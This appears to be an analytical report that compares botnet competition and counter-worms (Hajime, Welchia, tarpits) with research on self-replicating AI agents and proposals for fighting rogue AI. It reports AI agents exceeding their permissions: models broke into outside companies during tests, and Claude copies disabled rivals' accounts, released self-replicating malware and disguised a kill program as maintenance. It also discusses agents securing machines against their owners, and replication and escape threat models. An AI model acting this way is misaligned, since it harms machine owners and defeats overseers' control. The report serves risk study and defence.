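*Worm vs. Worm*, by Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004), proposes turning a malicious worm into an "anti-worm" that removes the original. They simulated this with Code Red, Blaster and Slammer and reported that it was effective, though with important limitations. *Encounter-based worms* (2007) describes such contests as predator worms against prey worms. The predator can "vaccinate" an uninfected machine by infecting and patching it, or remove the prey from an infected one.

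The main practical difficulty for a counter-worm is speed. Weaver and Ellis simulated two equally fast worms spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each copy trying 200 addresses a second. They released the counter-worm from one machine once the malicious worm had infected 30 machines, or 0.01% of the total. In the median run, the counter-worm saved fewer than 3% of the machines, which is close to its share of the starting infections, one in 31. Even a counter-worm released at the same moment as the malicious one would save only half the machines on average.

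At these settings the malicious worm would infect its first 30 machines in about four minutes and most of the pool in about 20. Nobody could analyse it and write a counter-worm in that time, so the defender would need one ready in advance and an automatic alarm to release it. But Weaver and Ellis report that the best detectors of the time raised a false alarm about once a day.

The equal-speed assumption is reasonable, because an attacker can copy any technique that makes the counter-worm faster. But the result applies to an outbreak that is over in minutes. Malware that disappears when a device reboots has to reinfect it, so over weeks a head start matters less and R₀ matters more.

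A counter-worm also adds traffic. Weaver and Ellis argue that an anti-Slammer worm released alongside Slammer would have been just as disruptive while it spread, and Welchia's scanning did overload networks. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* therefore judges defences by how many machines they protect, how much bandwidth they use and their peak rate of scanning. It suggests using active defences on private networks, where one organisation owns the machines and suffers any disruption.

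In *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets*, Yamaguchi (2020) tried to improve on Hajime. Earlier simulations had used a grid of 25 devices in which a worm could spread only to neighbouring devices. In them, Hajime cut Mirai's share of the devices to less than half, however long the devices went between reboots, but it filled the grid with copies of itself to do so.

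In Yamaguchi's extended model, the worm can infect devices that already have Mirai, and it deletes itself after a lifespan but leaves the device protected until the next reboot. A worm that was good at displacing Mirai worked whatever its lifespan, while the success of a weaker one depended on how long it stayed. This agrees with the two-strain model, in which a counter-worm that can take over infected devices needs a lower R₀. However, Yamaguchi's grid of 25 devices leaves out the random scanning that lets Mirai reach any public address.

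*Immune-Based Botnet Defense System* (Yamaguchi, 2025) describes a more recent design that uses two kinds of worm. "Phagocyte" worms infect bots and remove the malware. If they can't get in, "antibody" worms enter first and change the device's vulnerabilities so that the phagocytes can. In simulations and prototypes, the worms eliminated botnets that kept returning. On the open internet, though, making a device easier for the defender to enter might also help another attacker.

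### A virus expeller for manufacturers

In *Hey, you, keep away from my device*, Cao, Guan and colleagues (2017) proposed that manufacturers defend their own products with modified Mirai code. Their "virus expeller" has no attack or scanning code, so it doesn't spread from device to device. Instead, the manufacturer's server installs each copy.

The owner and the manufacturer first agree on a time. The owner opens a page on the manufacturer's website, which lets the server estimate the device's address, and then reboots the device to clear any malware. The server searches nearby addresses, logs in with the factory password and installs the expeller, which closes the ports Mirai uses and kills any copy of Mirai that infected the device first. The expeller then reports to the server every minute. If no report arrives for 70 seconds, the server treats the device as rebooted and tries to install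 the expeller again.

Cao and colleagues tested this on one Dahua recorder with read-only firmware and no password on its main account. Installation finished about ten seconds, on average, after the server began scanning the device. They compare this with an outside experiment in which Mirai took 98 seconds to infect a newly connected device. If 98 seconds were the average and attacks came at random, Mirai would still infect the device before installation finished about one time in ten. Network telescope data suggest that the average in 2016 and 2017 was longer, a little over an hour, which would lower the chance to about one in 400.

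The ten seconds don't include searching a range of addresses for a real customer's device. After an unplanned reboot, the server may take about a minute to detect that the expeller is gone. To test the protection, Cao and colleagues tried to get into the recorder with their own Mirai-derived scanner and by Telnet. Both attempts failed, which shows that the expeller closed the expected ports, but the team didn't expose the recorder to live malware.

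An agreed reboot makes the plan much closer to Bontchev's idea of consent than Hajime was. But in the first phase, the manufacturer scans the internet and installs the expeller without an appointment, and the expeller checks that it is on the right company's product only after it has entered. Cao and colleagues accept that the law would have to allow this. They also admit that owners may not cooperate, the same weakness they found in product recalls. Closing port 80 on the recorder would also lock owners out of its web page.

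De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues proposed AntibIoTic in the same year. It was closer to Hajime. It would spread to insecure devices the way Mirai did, then remove malware, secure the devices and notify their owners. A later version moved much of the work to a nearby computer that manages a group of devices, so the protection no longer depended on a worm.

### Tarpits

Defenders can also slow a botnet without logging in to anyone's device. A tarpit keeps the malware busy by accepting its connections and holding them open for as long as possible. This leaves the infected machine unchanged, whereas Provos (2004), in *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, suggested that honeypots immunise any infected machine that contacted them.

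Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found a way to attract Mirai bots to a tarpit. Mirai keeps no record of the addresses it has probed, so it will accept a reply from a machine it never contacted if the reply has the right port and number. A network telescope and honeypots supplied the infected devices' addresses and port numbers. The tarpit then sent each device 100 false replies a second, which Mirai treated as coming from new victims. Mirai can guess passwords on at most 128 connections at once, and the tarpit occupied 126 of them on average.

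In the main experiment, the tarpit ran for 35 days in March and April 2021 on one four-core server from 2011 that cost €35 a month. It trapped 202,003 of the 423,810 addresses on which Griffioen saw Mirai's scanner. On an average day, it held about 6,300 of the roughly 13,300 infected devices.

The best evidence of the tarpit's effect comes from 2,150 devices that stayed infected throughout. When the tarpit stopped, they almost immediately began making twice as many password guesses against the honeypots. Because this compares the same devices before and after, differences between trapped and untrapped devices can't explain the change.

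The effect on the whole botnet was smaller. The average time before a cleared device caught Mirai again rose from 12.1 to 14.6 hours. Griffioen calls this a 21% slowdown, which corresponds to an infection rate about 17% lower per uninfected device. The comparison has no separate control group, so changes in the operators' activity could explain some of the slowdown.

This result also means that Mirai's reproduction number (R₀) was probably at least 1.2, not the 1.0033 that Griffioen cites again as a reason to think tarpits could contain it. If R₀ were 1.0033, a 17% cut in the infection rate should have sent the botnet into steady decline, but Griffioen describes the system as remaining steady. R₀ could have been lower than 1.2 if operators were making up the losses by other means.

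About half of the devices escaped because many routers and internet providers block replies that no device behind them has requested. The tarpit caught 95% of infected devices in China but only 30% in the United States. Devices also escaped when their provider gave them a new address. Adding a second tarpit increased the number trapped by only 5%, so devices were not escaping because the server lacked capacity.

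Griffioen also checked whether the false replies would harm the devices' owners. Tests on four home routers, including a $20 model, found no measurable loss of speed. The thesis estimates that trapping 125,000 devices in one large Chinese network would send that network only 12 megabits of traffic per second, but at the thesis's own figure of 6.4 kilobits per second for each device, the total would be 800 megabits. The actual load was far smaller because the network never had that many infections at once.

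To find out what would eradicate a botnet, Griffioen built a simulation and checked it against the experiment.

| Simulated conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| 40% of devices are out of the tarpit's reach | The tarpit holds about half, and the botnet persists |
| 1,000 honeypots act as tarpits and can reach every bot that probes them | They can contain a botnet of 100,000 |
| 1,000 honeypots also exploit a flaw that freezes the malware for good | They trap 80% of infections in three days |
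| Devices lose their infection every day instead of every week | Some bots may always remain free |
| A new botnet starts with 1% of the pool | 1,000 tarpits delay its peak by only 11% compared with 100 |

The second case is plausible because a honeypot can get past many of the blocks by answering from the address that the bot has just probed, since the router lets through replies from that address. Reboots are more worrying because they free trapped devices, which can then catch Mirai again and spread it until a honeypot finds them. Griffioen assumed that infections last a week on average, but router infections in 2018 lasted only about 12 hours. Where infections are that short, tarpits might slow a botnet without eliminating it.

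Malware authors could also change the scanner to put a value calculated from a secret key in each probe, instead of the address it is probing. A central tarpit could then no longer forge replies, but honeypots answering real probes would still work. None of these methods affects the version of JackSkid for television boxes, which has no scanner.

### Comparing the models with real botnets

Exclusion is easiest to see on individual devices. MASUTA and SORA may be examples, since they shared no devices with other Mirai variants. The prediction of exclusion fits whole botnets less well, since Griffioen and Doerr found dozens of variants within three months.

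Some of this variety is explained by devices that only one botnet could enter, such as the old recorders that MASUTA entered with its own password. Hajime and Mozi coexisted much as models predict for two strains that infect separate pools of devices. Variants built from the same code may also have had such similar R₀ values that one would have needed longer than the study period to displace the others.

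The two-strain model treats every other botnet as a competitor, so it fails for proxy services that rent devices to one another. It would have predicted that IPIDEA's rivals would grow after the disruption, but several didn't.

A larger omission is that an operator can raise both β and the host pool, which the model holds fixed, in an afternoon, as Hajime's author did by adding the MikroTik exploit. Suppose defenders had permanently repaired 50,000 of the 100,000 devices in the example, just enough to stop malware with an R₀ of 2. If its operator then found a way into 20,000 other devices, the effective reproduction number would rise to 1.4, and the botnet would grow back to 20,000 bots without infecting any repaired device.

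## What botnet competition suggests about rival AI agent populations

Botnets depend on people to find new ways into devices. An AI agent that could find them itself could increase the number of machines open to it while it was spreading, without waiting for a developer. Since early 2025 several groups have tested whether agents can break into machines and copy themselves. Their tests did not set two spreading populations against each other, so most of what can be said about such rivalry comes from comparing agents with botnets.

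### How well AI agents can copy themselves

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. To replicate fully, an agent has to get into another machine, copy its weights and supporting software there, and get the copy running.

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers the separate steps of replication. They found that the models succeeded at many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat. In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues tested the whole process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, but on machines the agent could already use. One open-weight model succeeded 70% of the time.

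Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the first self-replication test to include the break-in. Its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Successes | Rate, leaving out refusals | Rate, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
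| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead, so the 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a different model. For the open-weight models, the rate without refusals is a better measure of the danger, because anyone who runs such a model can retrain it not to refuse.

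Copies could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Success rates for the larger Qwen model fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. Even at 6%, a population would grow if each copy got more than about 17 attempts before someone removed it.

The targets were easy, however, because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agent knew its address. Each target also had to have a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the real internet would be finding reachable, badly secured machines with such a chip.

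*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm directed by an open-weight model and released on a closed network of 33 machines. In 15 one-week runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8%, and took about five days to reach half of them. It also broke into machines through flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Every machine had at least one flaw, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall.

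Models are harder to run on cheap devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as television boxes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two main experiments. In one, a model with 26 billion parameters (weights) ran across 15 Android boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. It produced less than half a token, or word fragment, per second, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the other, a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but not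 the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and left the target machines open. He is right that this experiment doesn't show a small model breaking into real devices and spreading by itself. But Guan and colleagues tested break-ins with a model that needs a single data-centre GPU. The missing evidence is a test in which a small model breaks into ordinary, defended devices.

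### What agents have done outside tests

An AI model that can replicate itself won't necessarily try to. Air and colleagues report that success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. Prompting can lead models to replicate, however. In another study, 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given instructions such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026).

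AI agents have already broken into outsiders' systems by accident. In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into two outside companies. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during internal testing, Common Dreams reports. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. Neither company is reported to have found copies of the models spreading from the systems they entered.

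### METR's scenario two years later

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by the research organisation METR (2024), describes the broader danger that rogue AI agents could acquire money and computing power, multiply, and hide in groups of machines that the authorities could not practically shut down. METR nevertheless dropped the idea of a special evaluation threshold for this threat and chose to focus on more general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances.

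Several parts of the scenario have since become more plausible. In 2024 nobody had shown a model breaking into a machine and installing a working copy of itself. Openly available models can now do this, and Guan and colleagues have shown that they can also run a worm that uses the computers it infects to plan its next attacks. Meanwhile, AI companies have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

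80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether AI agents could start unauthorised copies inside AI companies, where the best models and a great deal of computing power are already in one place. An agent there would not need to capture cameras or television boxes, so the comparison with botnets would be of little use.

A large, lasting population of AI agents is still the part of the 2024 scenario with the least evidence. Every published chain of copies has been short, and the researchers either stopped it or kept it in a closed network.

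### Agents that removed one another

As of early December 2026, there is apparently no documented case of AI-directed malware removing a rival from other people's machines. PulseAugur's *AI worm deletes rival malware, seizes control of compromised systems* describes a worm that deletes competitors and steals passwords, as ordinary malware has done for years. Despite the title, nothing in the description suggests that an AI model directs the worm.

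The closest evidence is an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, published in *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Over four hours, they came to believe the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and released increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) adds that one copy wrote a program to keep killing its rivals' processes and disguised it as a "system health monitor".

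SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which three agents sharing a machine fought each other without being told to. It reports that Anthropic designed the test to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real deployments. The result is good evidence that agents can develop something like Mirai's removal routine by themselves. But all three had legitimate access to the machine from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent could keep out a rival that had to break in.

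It also shows that agents running the same model aren't necessarily allies. Competition depends on whether their goals are compatible, so one model could supply several rival populations.

### Would the first occupant keep its machine?

Botnet malware often fails to lock rivals out of a machine because it closes one entrance and leaves others open. Blocking a single port should be even less effective against an AI agent that looks for its own way in. In tests by Guan and colleagues, copies of the worm kept returning to difficult machines and trying different attacks until one worked.

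The occupant may have the same abilities, though, and it can inspect the machine from inside. On a server, it could find and repair several flaws, just as the ActiveMQ intruders repaired the one they had used. Even a capable occupant would find it much harder to repair a camera with signed firmware. So lockout would also work for AI agents where the occupant can change the software and finds flaws faster than its rivals do. That is more likely on servers than on the devices that botnets usually infect.

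Agents also have a stronger reason than most bots to keep a machine to themselves. Two copies of Mirai can share a camera because each is a tiny program. A model may need nearly all of a machine's memory, so a second model would slow the first down or stop it from running.

Some takeovers might change the agent and leave the machine alone. Researchers from Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, found that harmful instructions can pass between agents through files they keep and reread. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that a one-paragraph warning cuts this spread to almost nothing. A population that carried such a warning would have a simple form of lockout with no equivalent in Mirai, at least until somebody wrote instructions that got past it.

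### Would the largest population grow fastest?

A large Mirai botnet's advantage comes from its number of bots, but an agent's progress depends much more on the machine it runs on. In the worm built by Guan and colleagues, infected machines without a GPU sent queries to those that had one. An agent population with many cameras and few GPUs could therefore attack from thousands of devices but have very little capacity to plan the attacks.

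According to Stanciuc, Zhou and Freeman estimate that a network as large as Kimwolf, which they take as over two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, Nvidia chips common in data centres. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two of these chips, so renting 40 would cost roughly $2,400 to $3,800 a day. An agent population with that much money, whether or not it was honestly earned, could match the computing power of two million television boxes without breaking into any of them.

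The number of machines a population controls therefore matters less than it does for botnets, especially if agents can pay. A larger population might still benefit from having more experience to pass on, provided its members can share it. When small models in the Anthropic study left notes for later copies, success at setting up a copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. Sharing can be difficult, though, since Anthropic also notes that coordination gets much harder once agents depend on one another's work.

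On cheap devices, a small-model worm's first competitors would probably be ordinary botnets. The worm would take a day or more to make each copy, far longer than Mirai needed. On television boxes, it would encounter malware such as JackSkid that checks for new rivals, and it would have to avoid or disable that malware before it could finish installing itself.

### Separate kinds of machine

Hajime and Mozi hardly competed because they mostly entered different devices. Agents that can look up a newly published flaw and work out how to use it would be much more likely to enter the same devices. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, even a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. If a population has devices to itself only because it uses a particular password or old flaw, such agents would probably soon enter those devices too.

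Different hardware needs could keep rival AI agent populations apart. A large model needs a data-centre GPU and gains almost nothing from a router, while a small one can use machines that are of little use to the large one. The two could coexist, as botnets can when each has hosts that the other can't infect, unless the large model also used the cheap devices to hide its traffic or launch attacks.

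Rented servers are a third niche. A rival usually can't take one over by scanning for weak passwords, and both populations can rent from the same company. They would then compete for money, and inspections of customers' accounts could limit them more than any lockout by a rival.

### What a partial removal would leave

After the police action of March 2026, many smaller botnets were competing for the boxes that Kimwolf had infected. The same could happen with AI agents if their machines stayed online and insecure. It would be less likely with rented servers, because the hosting company can close the account, wipe the machine and rent it to another customer.

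An agent population could also fragment without losing any machines. If the authorities cut the links between groups of copies but left the copies running, each group would carry on with its own notes and its own idea of the task. Groups whose tasks drifted apart might start to treat each other as obstacles, as the three Claude copies did. Whether the groups become rivals therefore depends on how the copies determine what their task is. If every copy could check a common set of signed instructions, the groups might reunite instead.

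A worm that carries its own model could also regrow from a few surviving copies and, like Mozi, has no control server to seize. Participants in a crisis exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) thought an effective response to rogue agents that had spread widely might be nearly impossible. Some copies in Air and colleagues' study downloaded their weights from a public website without anyone suggesting it, which makes regrowth easier to imagine. Regrowth would be harder for a population that depends on a model only its developer holds.

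### Losing machines through its own faults

Some Mirai variants seem to have lost devices by crashing them. This problem could be worse for an AI worm, because it needs each machine for longer. If a copy took one day to produce another and devices stayed infected for 12 hours on average, as routers did in 2018, each copy would produce about half a copy before disappearing, and the population would shrink. The worm would have to survive reboots, copy itself faster or choose more stable machines.

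A model split into pieces across many devices is even more fragile. If each of 15 devices has a 5% chance of dropping out in a day, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 last the day is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Keeping spare pieces would help but would require more devices.

Agents can at least investigate a fault, which fixed malware can't. Whether this is enough depends on how often they make mistakes. In the 33-machine test, 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and malformed attack code caused most of the failures. On a real network, failed attacks could crash devices or alert someone. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could also detect the worm's large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine those devices.

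### Would competition keep any one population small?

Rivalry between AI agent populations could benefit everyone else if the worst outcomes require a single population to reach some critical size. Botnets on television boxes became smaller as more operators arrived, and AI agents split among rival populations would find it harder to mount one very large attack.

But the total number of infected boxes still rose, and the two-strain model doesn't predict a fall either. Ten populations of 1,000 agents can commit about as much fraud as one of 10,000. The effect on size also assumes that all the populations draw on the same limited pool of machines. A population that could rent machines or find new flaws could get around that limit, and pressure from rivals would give it a reason to try.

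Fighting also harms bystanders. In the Anthropic experiment, one agent considered cutting off the others' access to avoid an endless fight that would make the shared system unusable. If rival agents fought over someone's machine, the owner would have the same problem and might not know why.

### Selection for agents that are hard to remove

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution can act on AI systems too. It requires only that systems vary, that they pass traits to later versions, and that those traits affect which versions spread. Hendrycks was mainly concerned with competition between companies and armies, which may favour AIs that look after their own survival. The argument seems to apply even more directly to software that copies itself onto other people's machines, because the versions that resist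 removal remain.

Blind selection needs variation, but exact copies of a model all have the same weights. Machine reports from Anthropic's research that agents built on one model also tend to make similar choices. Selection would also be slow. Suppose 1% of a population has a trait that gives it 5% more surviving copies per generation. After seven generations, the most that Guan and colleagues saw in a week, the trait's share would be about 1.4%. It would need nearly 100 generations to reach half.

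This is a good reply to the claim that a population would quickly evolve by accident, but it is less convincing against faster kinds of change. The notes in Zhou and Freeman's study varied and passed to later copies, although the weights stayed the same. The worm in the 33-machine test could rewrite its own source code. Agents, or people who copy them, could also deliberately adopt a rival's successful trick in one generation, much as Mirai's operators copied passwords.

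Botnets only partly support the idea that selection favours aggression. Malware that removed rivals became common, but the operator who kept adding passwords did not get the largest botnet, and malware that crashed its hosts lost them sooner. Noisy scanning also attracts defenders. Selection seems likely to favour agents that are hard to notice and hard to remove, which are not necessarily the ones that attack rivals most.

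### Truces and mergers

Botnet operators seldom agree to leave each other's devices alone, although proxy services rent devices to one another. AI agents could negotiate much more easily, and some have. According to Machine, agents in several runs of the turf war apologised, removed their malicious code, arranged a truce and asked for a human to intervene. In a separate experiment, agents running competing businesses agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they had no private channel.

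Rogue populations would have a harder time keeping such a bargain, because no human or court would enforce it. Suppose that each of two populations gains 3 a day under a truce and 1 a day in a fight, while a surprise attack gains 5 on the first day and starts a permanent fight. Let *d* be the chance that both still exist the next day. Keeping the truce pays if:

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

This is true when *d* is at least one half, so even quite insecure populations could have reason not to attack each other. The calculation assumes that the victim notices the attack and knows who did it. A population that loses contact with a device may not be able to tell whether the owner rebooted it or a rival took it. Researchers had similar trouble recognising takeovers between Hajime and Mozi. If thefts go unnoticed, a population gains by attacking every day and has little reason to keep the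 truce. Prices on public listings are far easier to check, which may be why the collusion lasted.

If two rival populations merged, they would no longer need to watch each other, but they would have to agree on what the combined population is for. The turf war suggests that sharing a model isn't enough to produce that agreement. Populations with compatible aims might manage to merge, but a machine's owner would have no reason to welcome this, because both intruders would still be on the machine.

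### Does an occupant that secures its host help the owner?

Competition between AI agents for a machine sometimes benefits its owner. An agent that repairs a server's flaws keeps out other intruders, who might have encrypted the files or crashed the machine. If the repair remains after the agent has gone, the owner keeps that protection, whereas Hajime's firewall rules were temporary.

While the agent remains, however, securing the server also protects the agent from the owner. The server passes a security scan, so nobody looks further. Closing remote access can also shut out an administrator, as Hajime did to some internet providers. The FBI used the malware already on home routers to remove the GRU's files from them. If an occupant had closed such openings, investigators would have had fewer ways in. An administrator might also have left the disguised kill program in Anthropic's experiment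 running because it looked like maintenance.

An owner can judge the AI agents occupying a machine by what they still let the owner do. Helpful agents would tell the owner what they had changed, keep the owner's access working and leave when asked. A population under pressure from rivals has reasons to avoid all three, since a notice reveals where it is and rivals could get in through an open administrator account. Competition may therefore produce machines that are better secured against everyone, including their owners.

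## Proposals to release AI against rogue AI

If AI agents ever spread across other people's machines, one response would be to release other AI against them. Nobody appears to have tested such a tool against a spreading population of agents, so the evidence consists of expert analysis and crisis exercises. It also comes from only a few experts. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote the main paper and helped write the report on the main exercise. Ross Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's peer reviewers and has since responded to part of it.

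### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers only the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and a catastrophe is likely. A rogue AI here is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complained that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. The paper examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

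One option against rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

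Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many networks keep copies of the records, so names would keep working for about a day after the servers stopped, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

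The remaining option is "tool AI", narrow models with little or no freedom to act on their own. Vermeer describes two designs, digital vermin and hunter/killer AI, and judges them more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative.

### Digital vermin

Digital vermin would copy themselves onto the machines that a rogue AI uses and consume the computing power it needs. Vermeer credits the idea to a colleague, Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from simulations and running wild on real computers. The vermin would need:

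- enough hacking ability to get into new machines, stay there and run programs
- the ability to rewrite themselves, so that they could settle on unfamiliar machines and compete with the rogue AI
- ideally, a kill switch for use after the crisis.

Vermeer compares vermin to fork bombs, which keep starting new processes until the machine can do nothing else, and to cryptojacking malware, which secretly uses other people's machines to earn cryptocurrency. Vermin would do useless calculations instead.

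Both of these harm the machine's owner, and so would vermin. Suppose that each copy of a rogue AI starts two more before somebody removes it, and that halving its computing power halves the number of copies it makes. If vermin took half of a machine's power, they would have to be on every machine the AI used just to stop the number of copies from growing. If they took 90%, they would need to be on only about 56% of the machines, but the owners of those machines would have to share the remaining 10% with the rogue AI. Vermin could work better against a model that needs nearly all of a machine's memory, since filling part of the memory might stop it.

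Vermin on cheap devices would achieve very little, because a rogue AI with money could easily rent as much computing power as it lost there. To hurt such an AI, the vermin would have to get into data centres, where they would also slow down everyone else's work.

Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it against the vermin. Software that rewrites itself can also lose its kill switch by accident. If a million vermin are running and one in a thousand has lost the switch, using it leaves 1,000 running, and their copies will probably ignore it too. Even Mozi, which could not rewrite itself, survived its shutdown command.

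### Hunter/killer AI

Hunter/killer AI would enter machines, find the rogue AI and remove it. It would need the same hacking ability as vermin, and would have to defeat an opponent that adapts and may have a great deal of computing power. It would also have to remain under human control or reliably share human aims.

Vermeer suspects that no system can both defeat a rogue AI and stay under control. A rogue AI can change its methods and ignore damage to bystanders. An AI sent to hunt it may be too slow or too limited to beat it if it has to wait for approval or for another model to check its actions. Without those restrictions, the hunter could become a second rogue AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, likewise expects that an effective hunter would need to be about as unconstrained as its target.

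Vermeer does suggest that greater computing power might make up for the restrictions on the hunter AI, if an AI's abilities depend on computing power. The rogue AI would have to take its computing power from scattered, defended machines, whereas the hunter could have whole data centres to itself. This argument is plausible for finding software flaws and planning attacks. It would be much weaker if the rogue AI had started inside an AI company and could use the company's own chips.

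Running the hunter in a data centre might also make it easier to control. Defenders could keep the model there, send out only small programs that follow its instructions, and stop the whole operation by switching the model off. But the programs would depend on their connection to the model, which the rogue AI could try to block and an internet shutdown would cut.

Breaking into the rogue AI's machines may be harder than Vermeer allows. The paper assumes that defenders could build a tool with the necessary hacking ability, because a rogue AI would already have shown that it was possible. It also assumes, in a footnote, that the rogue AI has not protected its machines against that tool. The history of botnets counts against this second assumption, since even Mirai tried to block the route it had used to infect a machine.

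### What would go wrong again

The nearest precedents for hunter/killer AI are Welchia, which removed Blaster, and Hajime, which tried to keep Mirai out. A more capable tool might avoid the failures that came from poor programming or limited abilities, but others came from entering strangers' machines without permission.

| Earlier failure | Would hunter/killer AI repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Welchia's scanning clogged networks | It could scan more slowly, but might then fall behind the rogue AI |
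| Hajime's protection vanished at every reboot | It could repair many servers for good, but few cameras or routers |
| Hajime locked internet providers out of their customers' routers | It could check who was using a connection before closing it |
| BrickerBot's author did not know what depended on a device | It could learn more from inside the machine, but not everything |
| Nobody could test the worms on every machine they might enter | Yes |
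| Owners did not know who had changed their devices | Yes, unless the government responsible told them |
| Anyone who stole Hajime's keys could command every copy | Yes, and a rogue AI that is good at hacking might be the thief |

Hunter/killer AI would also have more difficulty than Welchia in identifying its targets. Blaster had no legitimate use, so Welchia could safely delete any copy it found. But a rogue AI may be running a model that thousands of companies use legally, such as Qwen, which the agents installed in tests by Air and colleagues. The hunter would have to judge each copy by what it was doing.

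Even a small error rate could make most removals mistakes if legitimate copies of a model far outnumber rogue ones. Suppose a million machines run a model legitimately and 1,000 run rogue copies. A hunter that recognises 99% of the rogue copies and mistakes 1% of the legitimate ones for rogues would remove 990 rogue copies and 10,000 legitimate ones. About ten in every eleven removals would be mistakes.

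An AI that a state released to hunt rogue AI would be hard to distinguish from an autonomous cyber-weapon. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that such weapons are a credible route to catastrophe, though it supports using AI for defence.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how officials might behave in such a crisis. Smith and colleagues ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, and 11 to 14 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

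In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
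| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate closely. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have entered and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

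In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories. In all four runs they wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. This is reasonable evidence that a frightened government would be tempted to use a hunter/killer AI if it had one, but it isn't evidence that the tool would work.

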